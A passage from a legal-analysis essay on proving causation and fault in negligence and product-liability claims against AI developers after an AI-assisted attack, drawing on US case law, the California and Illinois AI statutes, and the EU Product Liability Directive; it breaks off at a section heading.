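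Uplift matters little to causation in the warning claim. The claimants need to show only that a call to the police would probably have prevented the attack, so they could win even if ChatGPT never told the killer anything useful. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the police would have investigated, a 60 per cent chance that they would then have taken away her access to guns or got her effective treatment, and a 70 per cent chance that this would still have prevented an attack eight months later. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 38 per cent, so the claimants would lose. The developer faces the same problem with the replaceability defence, which also depends on several likely events all happening.

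A report to the police would not necessarily have been enough, as *Tarasoff* shows. The therapist told the campus police, who detained the patient briefly and let him go. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later. But the claimants in Tumbler Ridge need not identify the exact measure that would have worked. Police, doctors, relatives or the school might each have done something, and several imperfect chances to prevent an attack can together amount to a good chance of preventing it.

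The evidence on these questions is in two countries. OpenAI wants the cases tried in British Columbia. It says that the witnesses and records are there, and that courts there could best judge the roles of the police, mental health services and gun regulation. The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). A court would need the American records to judge whether OpenAI was careless, and the Canadian ones to judge whether a warning would have made any difference.

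The public may not see the logs for some time. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full account history sealed, arguing that disclosure could interfere with the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy regulator to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The regulator is examining, among other things, whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced behaviour.

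A claim for failure to warn might be easier to prove in the running example than in Tumbler Ridge. If the developer's filters had flagged the attacker in the first month, a report would have reached the police about three months before the attack, rather than eight as in Tumbler Ridge. A search might also have found suspicious materials or equipment, whereas a gun in a house may be legal. The police would probably have taken a credible report of a biological weapon more seriously than one of many violent conversations. But if the filters never flagged the attacker, the families would first have to prove that a careful developer's filters would have done so.

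## When the developer's own assessment becomes evidence

Suppose the developer of the hosted model wrote a report on the model's risks before releasing it and published a summary, as SB 53 requires of large developers. After the attack, the families' lawyers would read the summary and ask the court to order the developer to disclose the full report. The table lists four invented findings and how each side could use them.

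| Finding in the report | How the families would use it | How the developer would use it |
|---|---|---|
| A biology graduate might use the model to plan an attack | The harm was foreseeable, and the developer knew of the risk | The developer looked for the danger before anyone was hurt |
| In a trial, 15 per cent of graduates completed a task with the model and 10 per cent without it | The model can give this kind of help | The risk ratio of 1.5 implies only a 33 per cent probability of causation |
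| The safeguards refused 95 per cent of dangerous test questions | The developer knew that a persistent user might get an answer | The developer measured its safeguards and had grounds to trust them |
| Managers postponed automatic account suspensions until after release | The developer knew of a precaution and left it out | The suspensions were blocking too many innocent users |

The first finding would probably establish that the attack was foreseeable. A developer that described this kind of attack in its own report can hardly argue, as the fertiliser makers in *Arcadian* did, that nobody could have foreseen it. The report also proves that the developer knew of the danger, which matters for punitive damages, the extra sum that a court may award to punish especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan cites the Second Restatement, under which "reckless indifference to the rights of others" can justify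 such an award. Managers who knew of the danger and still postponed the suspensions would have trouble denying that they were recklessly indifferent.

The trial result is evidence of general causation. It cannot show that the model helped this attacker, because the developer finished the report before the attacker used the model. The families still need the conversations and the attacker's notes, but a detailed report could make those records stronger evidence. Suppose testers found that the hosted model could solve a problem that the open-weight model could not. If the notes show that the attacker was stuck on that problem, the report would weaken the replaceability defence.

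A court could easily misread a precautionary finding, because the families' lawyer might present "cannot rule out" as a confession. The phrase is good evidence that the developer knew of a possible danger, but poor evidence that the danger was real. If courts treated such statements as admissions, developers would learn to write "we found no evidence of uplift" instead, which can be just as true but is much less informative.

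US rules of evidence also treat the two sides differently. Claimants can generally use a developer's own statements, such as a safety report, against it. If the developer offers the same report to prove that its model was safe, the report may be hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone the other side cannot cross-examine. The developer can usually solve this by calling the people who ran the tests as witnesses, but the claimants can then question them about the tests they didn't run.

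### Reassuring reports and hindsight

If the developer instead concluded that its model added little to what a biology graduate could find online, its assessment would help the defence on breach and punitive damages. It would also give some support to the claim that the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model. How much the assessment helps depends on the quality of the testing.

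The suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, is an early case in which both sides rely on the same tests. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. The scorecard cannot resolve the dispute, because the family is challenging how OpenAI produced it.

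Jurors would read either kind of report knowing that 120 people had died. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, while most of the second group found the city negligent. After an attack, jurors may see an alarming report as a warning that the developer ignored, and a reassuring one as a blunder or a cover-up.

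Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of reports. Suppose developers release 50 models and correctly report a 2 per cent chance that each will contribute to an attack. On average, one model will contribute to an attack, and a jury will read only that model's report. The jurors may conclude that its developer badly underestimated the danger, even though the estimate was correct.

A figure written down before the attack can protect a developer from being judged in hindsight. Suppose the report put the chance of an attack with 120 deaths at 1 per cent, and a safeguard costing $10 million would have halved that chance. At the earlier illustrative value of $10 million per death, the safeguard would have prevented an expected $6 million of harm, so a reasonable developer could have decided against it. A juror who thinks after the attack that the chance must have been 5 per cent would value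 the safeguard at $30 million and call the decision careless. The defence can answer that juror with the dated estimate, unless the families can show that the developer reached 1 per cent by testing too little.

### How assessment duties affect a negligence claim

If a developer breaks a law on risk assessment, the families can use the violation to help prove that it breached its duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this applies when legislators designed the statute to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. States give such violations different weight. In California, a qualifying violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

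It is uncertain whether SB 53 qualifies. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, described it as focusing on transparency rather than liability. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said that the Attorney General's office enforces its penalties. A developer would cite both facts to argue that legislators did not mean to set a standard for private lawsuits. The families could reply with the legislators' findings, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Negligence law uses the same terms, and a mass-casualty weapons attack is plainly among the harms the Act addresses. The families' argument seems stronger, at least for treating a violation as evidence of carelessness. Illinois's ban on private suits under SB 315 makes the same argument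 harder there, though it doesn't expressly stop a court from considering a violation in an ordinary negligence claim.

Many violations would not help the families' case. If the developer tested its model properly but failed to publish the summary, it broke the law, but publishing the summary would hardly have stopped the attacker. A broken promise about safeguards would help them more. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If this developer's framework promised account suspensions for any model with dangerous biological capabilities, and the developer released such a model without them, the violation concerns a precaution that might have prevented the attack. If broken promises can be used this way, though, cautious lawyers will advise developers to promise less.

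Industry custom limits how far that advice can go. If rival developers run trials with human participants and this one used only written tests, the families can point to the difference. If every developer did equally little, courts would not have to accept that custom as the standard. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk without one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may already carry legal weight.

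Violating the law hurts a developer's case more than complying with it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless legislators provide otherwise, courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. This is sensible for laws like SB 53, which largely let the developer choose its own tests and safeguards.

### What SB 813 gives an audited developer

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early draft of the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. The committee's analysts objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured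 people to bear losses they did not cause. BillTrack50 describes a milder version, in which certification would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. In May 2025, a committee held the bill back.

The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the defence nor the presumption. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the fact that an auditor examined a system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audited developer can therefore ask the jury to count the audit as evidence of care, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Audits are voluntary, and a developer is not liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard, which leaves a court free to consider the failure alongside other evidence.

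Even this modest help will take time to arrive, because the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", the expert auditors that the law envisages. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, creating a state registry of AI auditors. The audit clause is also of little use in proving causation, because an auditor who approved the developer's controls would know no more than the developer's own testers about what the attacker later learned from the model.

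### Does liability discourage investigation?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating dangers because claimants can use the results against them. The results could help show that a model caused harm and that its developer knew of the danger, and evidence of knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages. A developer may therefore choose not to run a test, follow up a worrying result, or publish it. Companies that sold toxic substances faced the same temptation. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that market pressure would create much of this temptation even without liability, because bad results also damage a company's reputation.

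Test results help claimants mainly when a developer finds a danger and then does too little about it. A developer that finds the danger and adds good safeguards strengthens its defence and makes an attack less likely. One that avoids testing can still be liable, because negligence law also covers risks that a careful developer would have discovered. The temptation not to test is strongest where there is no industry custom yet and the remedy is expensive. Unfortunately, both are true of research into new kinds of dangerous capability, where society most needs developers to test.

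The argument also assumes that no regulator counteracts the temptation. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face agencies that can demand tests or disclosure, and Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI. The state laws have made this less true, because California now requires large developers to publish something about a frontier model's catastrophic risks when they release it. But the laws do not specify which tests to run, so a developer can still decide how hard to look for risks.

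The argument also assumes that developers respond to the incentive. Ramakrishnan warns only against assuming that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. Anthropic's system cards are some evidence against a strong effect, since they include statements about uplift that a claimant's lawyer could use against the company. But they cannot show what Anthropic or anyone else decided not to investigate. Lawsuits also bring out information, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private litigants' investigations have helped to start car recalls. Liability may therefore lead developers to disclose less before an attack, while helping the public learn more afterwards.

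### The incentive to release open weights

Causation rules may also influence how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding whether to release its model's weights (the parameters) openly, despite the greater risk of misuse. The developer would have no logs of how others used the open model, so victims of an attack would find it harder to prove that the attacker used it. Open release could therefore reduce the developer's risk of liability. In negligence, the possibility that a jury will find the open release itself careless is a deterrent. Strict liability removes that deterrent because it does not depend on whether the developer was careless.

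The table tests this with invented probabilities for an attack like the one in the running example, with damages of $1.2 billion.

| | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the families prove causation | 50% | 20% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| Chance that the families also prove breach | 50% | 80% |
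| Expected damages in negligence | $3 million | $3.84 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $1.2 million by choosing the open release, even though it doubles the risk. Under negligence, the open release costs it more, but only if juries are much more likely to find an open release careless. If the chance of proving breach were 60 per cent instead of 80, expected damages would be $2.88 million, and the open release would again be slightly cheaper.

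The legal argument holds, but the expected damages are small compared with what a leading developer earns by charging for a hosted model. Few companies would give up that income to save a million dollars. The effect is more plausible for a developer that already wants to release its weights for other reasons, because the law gives it little reason to hesitate.

A hosted developer can exploit the same rule more easily, by keeping its customers but deleting their conversations after a few weeks. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before anyone knows of an attack is ordinarily lawful. The causation requirement therefore probably does more harm through its effect on log retention, which is another reason to require developers to keep flagged conversations.

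### Making developers look

Ramakrishnan's main proposal is to make investigation mandatory and empower independent experts to check that developers do it properly. A developer that must run a test cannot avoid the evidence by declining to run it. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois will require them from 2028. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Illinois auditors' reports must include any material deviation from the law and the reason for it. An outside auditor's list of deviations would be strong evidence of breach. The public will see only a summary, so the families would probably need a court order to get the full report.

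Those audits mainly check compliance, and a developer can comply with a weak framework. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, which the committee quotes, would go further by having evaluators read the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement with its main claims. A draft federal bill would require licensed outsiders to verify compliance and assess the adequacy of developers' frameworks twice a year.

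Outside evaluators may not be independent of developers. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many evaluation organisations, and that some may still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on developers' goodwill for access to models, which a legal right of access would make unnecessary. The financial ties need separate rules, such as SB 813's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result. Trade associations opposing AB 1405 said that the AI auditing profession is "virtually non-existent". If they are right, early audits may deserve little weight in court.

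Another response is to stop claimants from using risk reports in court. US law already limits the use of some safety work: claimants generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, and many states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. A similar rule for AI risk reports would encourage candour, but it would take away claimants' best evidence of what the developer knew. It could also reward a developer that recorded a grave danger and released the model anyway. A narrower rule seems better. If a developer promptly reported a test result to a regulator and acted on it, courts could bar claimants from using the result to support punitive damages but still let them use it to prove negligence.

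Legislators could also penalize developers for remaining ignorant of the harm their models might do. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone and either failed to look for and disclose the harm or employed no independent evaluators. Directors who had hired no evaluators could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. Personal liability matters because extra damages don't deter a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such measures can fully offset the incentives that liability creates, so he also wants regulation.

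Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough, standardised safety documentation reduces responsible developers' liability because they can use it to show they took care. They propose adding templates to NIST's framework for recording how a company dealt with safety problems, which risks it accepted and why. The templates would also guard against "strategic overlooking", a phrase from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where officials followed formal procedures but avoided uncomfortable facts.

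Their main support comes from a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good documentation can greatly reduce an operator's exposure. But nuclear operators are unusual because US law caps their liability for an accident, so a damaging document can't raise what they owe above the cap. Kierans and colleagues would use a similar cap to encourage AI developers to seek certification, but they concede that a cap doesn't limit the harm itself. In the running example, it could leave part of the families' losses uncompensated.

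Without a cap, a record of accepted risks would help a developer that had good reasons for its decisions and hurt one that did not. Courts should welcome a record that separates the two, but a careless developer would not write one voluntarily, so the documentation standard needs to be compulsory. If the developer in the running example had been required to record why it postponed the account suspensions, the families would not have to guess at its reasons, and its managers might have thought harder before agreeing to the delay.

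## Proposals to ease the claimant's burden of proof

The developer's reports, the logs and the attacker's notes may still leave the probability of causation below 50 per cent. Courts have faced this difficulty in other fields, and Ramakrishnan observes that they often relax the ordinary rules when those rules would defeat a whole category of plausible claims. He applies the point to a cyberattack that a model may have made possible, where a judge would otherwise have little basis for letting a jury hear the case. Courts have developed several relaxed rules, but for different kinds of uncertainty, and most fit the running example badly.

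### Inferring causation from carelessness

In 1989 a US naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of Danocrine, a drug for endometriosis. She took that dose for a month, developed a rare lung disease and died of it in 1991. The government admitted negligence but disputed causation. Her husband had no statistics to offer because hardly anyone had ever taken such a high dose. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998) nevertheless upheld an award of about $1 million.

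Judge Guido Calabresi asked separately whether the drug had caused the disease and whether the overdose had. On the drug, he relied on a lung specialist who had excluded the other known drug-related causes and found the timing typical of a drug reaction. On the overdose, he relied mainly on a rule from earlier cases. Under that rule, if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a type of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant can respond with evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver who had no lights at night might show that bright street lamps made them unnecessary.

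The running example divides in the same way, into the model's role and the role of the missing safeguards, and Calabresi's rule applies to the safeguards. If there was a 67 per cent probability, based on the attacker's notes, that the model made the difference, the families would no longer need separate proof that safeguards had at least a 75 per cent chance of working. The jury could infer this because the safeguards are meant to stop such attackers. If the model probably made no difference, the rule does not help the families, because Calabresi held that the drug's role needed its own proof.

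The families might try to extend the rule to cover the model's role. Calabresi (2006), in *Williams v. Utica College of Syracuse University*, shows why this would probably fail. A masked man had assaulted a student in her dormitory room, and a jury could have found the college careless for leaving an entrance unwatched. She lost because nobody identified the man, and he might have been a resident entitled to be in the building. Calabresi explained that the rule in *Zuchowicz* applies "in the absence of any other explanation". The published papers and the open-weight model are other explanations, because the attacker may have relied on them instead, and the hosted model's developer did not control them.

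Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, doubts that *Zuchowicz* was right. Failing to light a staircase greatly increases the chance of a fall, so if someone falls there, the failure is good evidence of the cause. But conduct can also be negligent because it slightly increases the chance of a terrible harm, or because nobody knows whether it increases the chance at all. Abraham thinks the evidence about the overdose showed only "a risk that there was an increased risk". The same could be true of a developer that released a model knowing it could not rule out dangerous uplift. The release might be negligent because thousands could die, even if the chance was small, but such negligence is almost no evidence that the model helped a particular attacker.

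The reply is that the inference is optional and the developer can rebut it. Abraham reads *Zuchowicz* as leaving the burden of proof on the claimant, and a judge can still dismiss the claim after hearing the defendant's evidence. He would also look for three conditions: the claimant cannot prove causation by ordinary means, there is no serious alternative cause, and the defendant has not refuted the claimant's account of the risk. The rule seems fair if it applies only to the safeguards, because the developer left them out and so nobody can observe how they would have performed.

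Some courts have gone further. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Unlike the Massachusetts court in *Ford v. Trident Fisheries*, the court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him.

### Presuming that someone would have heeded a warning

People injured by a product often claim that its maker did not warn them of a danger. It is hard to prove that they would have read and obeyed a warning, so many US courts presume they would have, unless the maker shows otherwise. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption.

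An on-screen warning would have been useless in the running example, because the attacker wanted to cause the harm. The presumption is more relevant to a warning the developer should have given the police. In the earlier illustration based on the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the claimants lost because there was only about a 38 per cent chance that the police would have investigated, acted effectively and prevented the attack. If a court presumed that the police would have investigated, the chance would rise only to 42 per cent. If the court also presumed that they would have acted effectively, the chance would be 70 per cent and the claimants would win.

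Extending the presumption this far is questionable. Consumers usually want to protect themselves, whereas police officers have to choose among many reports and may lack legal grounds for a search. But nobody knows what the police would have done because the company made no report, and the company could rebut the presumption by showing how the police had handled similar reports. It therefore seems reasonable to presume that the police would have investigated a credible weapons report, but not that they would have prevented the attack.

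### Shifting the burden to the defendant

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man could not prove whose gun it came from. California's highest court shifted the burden of proof, holding each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not fired the shot. Otherwise both would have escaped liability, although one of them had caused the injury.

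This rule would suit a case in which the attacker's notes proved that the crucial answer came from one of two carelessly safeguarded models but did not identify which. It suits the running example less well. The victim in *Summers* knew that a careless hunter had shot him, but in the running example a careless party might not have caused the attack at all, because the answer may have come from a published paper or from an open-weight model whose developer took proper care.

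Shifting the burden also has a smaller effect than it might seem. Abraham explains that a defendant who bears the burden loses unless its evidence shows that its negligence probably made no difference. The shift therefore decides cases in which the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If the only evidence put the probability of causation at 29 per cent, the developer could rely on the other 71 per cent and win.

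US rules on compensation for radiation exposure ease the burden more modestly. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), it is enough that the exposure was as likely as not to have caused the harm. This standard would change the result in the earlier example of Model B, where the attacker's notes left the probability at exactly 50 per cent.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, may be a better precedent for AI. A lifeguard might have saved them and could at least have testified about what happened. Because the hotel's carelessness had deprived the family of that evidence, the court made the hotel disprove causation. A developer that carelessly fails to keep conversations about weapons similarly deprives claimants of evidence.

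The developer could reply that it deletes conversations to protect users' privacy, whereas the hotel had no comparable excuse. Privacy is a good reason not to shift the burden of proof whenever logs are missing, but it is a weaker reason if the developer's own filters had flagged the conversations as possible weapons work, or if a law required the developer to keep them. Shifting the burden only in those cases would reduce the incentive to delete incriminating logs without requiring developers to keep every conversation.

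### Dividing liability by market share

Between the 1940s and 1971, many pregnant American women took the drug DES to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed cancer, but by then few could find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have supplied the pills the mother took. Abraham points out that this measures damages by the probability that each company's product caused the injury.

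Market share is a sensible estimate of that probability only because the pills were made to the same formula and were equally dangerous. AI models differ in capability and safeguards. Suppose Developer A's model handles 90 per cent of chatbot conversations and gives a would-be attacker a useful answer once in 1,000 attempts. Developer B's model handles the other 10 per cent and gives a useful answer once in 10 attempts. If attackers choose between the models as other users do, A's model supplies only about 8 per cent of the useful answers, but under market-share liability A would pay 90 per cent of the damages.

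The other difference is that a hosted developer may have a dated log of the exact answer its model gave, whereas the daughters were trying to trace a purchase made decades earlier. If such a log identifies the model, estimating shares is unnecessary. If every hosted developer's complete logs show that the attacker never used its model, suspicion falls on open-weight models, and downloads are a poor measure of how often people use them.

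A court could instead use shares of risk, based partly on the models' test results. This might work if the attacker had clearly relied on one of several open-weight models but had wiped the machine that would have shown which one. It would still not establish that the attacker needed a model at all. In *Sindell*, by contrast, the daughters alleged that DES had caused their cancers and were uncertain only about which company had made it.

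### Liability for increasing the risk

English law makes an exception to the ordinary rule of causation for claimants who cannot identify the source of their disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine which exposure had started the cancer, so every employer would have escaped liability under the ordinary rule. The House of Lords held that the workers needed to prove only that each employer had materially increased the risk.

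On the same principle, a good uplift trial might give the families most of what they need to prove causation, because the court would ask whether the model makes an attack more likely, which is roughly what an assessor asks before a model's release. But English courts keep the exception narrow. It is meant for cases where scientific knowledge cannot identify the source of the harm and the possible sources cause harm in much the same way. Two models that gave the attacker the same answer might be similar enough, but a model and the attacker's own training probably would not be. A missing chat log is also a gap in the evidence about one person rather than a limit of scientific knowledge.

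The rule could be harsh on defendants. In *Sienkiewicz*, an employer was fully liable although there was only about a 15 per cent chance that it had caused the cancer. If courts applied this to AI, every careless developer whose model the attacker had found useful might owe damages for all 120 deaths. The House of Lords had tried to soften the rule in *Barker v Corus* (2006) by making each defendant pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months, largely because many former employers were insolvent or impossible to trace.

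### Damages in proportion to the probability

Courts could apply the approach in *Barker* generally and award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. At the 28.6 per cent implied by the laboratory trial, the developer in the running example would pay about $340 million of the families' $1.2 billion in losses. It would pay nothing under the ordinary rule. The table compares the rules, assuming that the developer was careless and that proper safeguards would have worked.

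| Probability that the model made the difference | Ordinary rule | Burden shifted to the developer | Full liability for increasing the risk | Proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Nothing | Nothing | $1.2 billion | About $340 million |
| 50% | Nothing | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| 67% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | About $800 million |

Proportional damages would largely remove the conflict between an assessor's measure and a court's. In the earlier comparison, the ordinary rule charged Model A's developer too much and Model B's developer nothing. Proportional damages would charge each developer for the deaths its model caused. Model B caused one-sixth of an expected 480 deaths a year, or 80, and Model A caused two-thirds of 60, or 40. The developer of the more dangerous model would therefore pay more, if it could afford to.

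Under this change, families with a strong case, such as a 67 per cent probability that the model contributed to the attack, would receive only two-thirds of what they get now. Developers could also face a claim after any attack in which someone had consulted their models, however unlikely it was that the models contributed. A minimum probability of perhaps 10 per cent would exclude the weakest claims, but it would add another arbitrary threshold.

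The uncertainty of the estimate is a bigger problem. Within the trial's margin of error, proportional damages could be anything from nothing to about $740 million. The ordinary rule is also affected, because a small change in the estimate can move the award from nothing to $1.2 billion. Small errors change the award less under proportional damages.

Courts would need to define the probability carefully. Some US states already compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent, a loss of 14 percentage points. Abraham notes that a lost chance differs slightly from the probability of causation. Of every 100 such patients diagnosed late, 75 would die, 14 of them because of the delay, so the probability that the delay caused a given death is about 19 per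 cent.

The difference is much larger when success is rare. Model A deprives potential victims of only a 2 per cent chance of escaping harm, although the probability of causation after a successful attack is 67 per cent. If the developer paid the families 2 per cent of their losses, it would pay far too little unless everyone endangered by a failed attack could also sue.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

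The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines several of these aids. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for deaths, injuries and some other damage without proof of carelessness. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

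Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Claimants ordinarily cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but if a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The model's release date would therefore determine which rules apply, even if the attack came years later.

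Suppose the attack in the running example happened in an EU country, with a model released there in 2027. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a free service can qualify if the company supplies it commercially. Families with a plausible claim could ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and other people's interests. If the developer refused, the court would presume the model was defective. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help with conversations the developer had already deleted.

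Claimants must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once they have proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". This presumption resembles Calabresi's rule but is stronger, because the developer has to rebut it. It is unclear how a court would apply the test to a model with weak safeguards, since there have been too few AI-assisted weapons attacks for any kind of damage to be typical.

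The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is "likely". A 29 per cent probability would not be enough, but the presumption could help families with a stronger case. A German judge, for example, must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, so a claimant with a 67 per cent probability might win only with the presumption.

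European policymakers worried mostly about complexity inside the AI system. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) studied cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*. They argued that even an expert with access to the training data and logs could struggle to explain why such a system had caused an accident, and that the law should therefore ease the victim's burden of proof. In a weapons case, the model's answer may be clear, but it is hard to prove what the attacker would have done without it. A court might not regard that difficulty as technical complexity.

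The directive prohibits national courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act, such as the attacker's crime, also caused the harm. This makes it much harder for the developer to argue that the crime broke the causal chain. But the rule applies only if the defect was also a cause, so the developer could still argue that the attack would have succeeded with a safe model.

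### Is a model that helps an attacker defective?

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A kitchen knife is not defective merely because someone uses it to kill, and the developer could similarly argue that its model worked perfectly because it answered questions about biology accurately.

The families have a good answer if the model was supposed to refuse. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and developers publicly test for misuse by would-be attackers, which suggests they foresee it. Where a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A chatbot's weapons filter has that purpose, even though the chatbot as a whole has others, and a defective component can make the whole product defective. The families' case would be weaker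 if the model had only explained ordinary science, which no one expects it to refuse. Showing that the developer's next model had better safeguards would not be enough to prove the earlier one defective.

The developer might also argue that the harm came from information and not from software. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerously wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective under the old directive. A chatbot differs from a newspaper column because software composes each answer and controls whether the user receives it. The families should therefore base their claim on the software's failure to refuse, not on the contents of the answer.

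The court presumes a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If courts treat this duty as such a requirement, a developer that skipped the assessment would have to prove that its model was not defective.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may limit this defence. The test is objective, so a developer that avoided looking for a danger cannot use the defence if competent testing would have found it. This partly removes the incentive to stay ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan.

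The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some open-weight models. Ramakrishnan finds a similar gap in US product liability law, which covers only the commercial sale or distribution of products.

Hilbert proposes an American counterpart to the presumption of defect. When an AI system causes a foreseeable type of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The families would then not have to prove what was wrong with a model they cannot inspect. But they would first have to show that the model caused the harm, which is their main difficulty.

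### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. The directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, according to the recitals of the product liability proposal in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

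The proposal contained a narrow presumption of causation. If a developer had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and the breach had probably influenced what the AI system produced, the court could presume that the breach caused the output. The claimant still had to prove that the output led to the damage. In the running example, the presumption could have linked the missing safeguards to the answer the attacker received, but the families would still have had to prove that the attack depended on that answer.

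The withdrawal therefore weakens the families' position less than it might seem, at least against a commercial developer, whose fault they need not prove under the Product Liability Directive. It may matter more if the attacker used an open-weight model that its developer had released non-commercially, because the families would then have to rely on national negligence law, without common European rules on disclosure or presumptions.

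## Proposals to drop proof of fault or proof of harm

Presumptions and shifted burdens make parts of a claim easier to prove, while other proposals remove a part altogether. The table shows what the families, a prosecutor or a regulator would still have to prove under each proposal, with an ordinary negligence claim for comparison.

| Proposal | Was the developer careless? | Did the model make the difference? | Was there harm? |
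|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence claim | Must prove | Must prove | Must prove |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | No proof needed | Must prove | Must prove a catastrophe |
| Extra damages after a near miss | No proof needed, if combined with strict liability | Must prove for the smaller harm | Must prove the smaller harm |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | No proof needed | Depends on the trigger | Must prove a loss |
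| Crime of failing to prevent harm | The developer must prove it took care | Must prove | Must prove |
| Penalty for failing to assess | Must prove only the failure to assess | No proof needed | No proof needed |
| Compensation fund | No proof needed | Presumed, or irrelevant | Must prove |

### What the model bill removes

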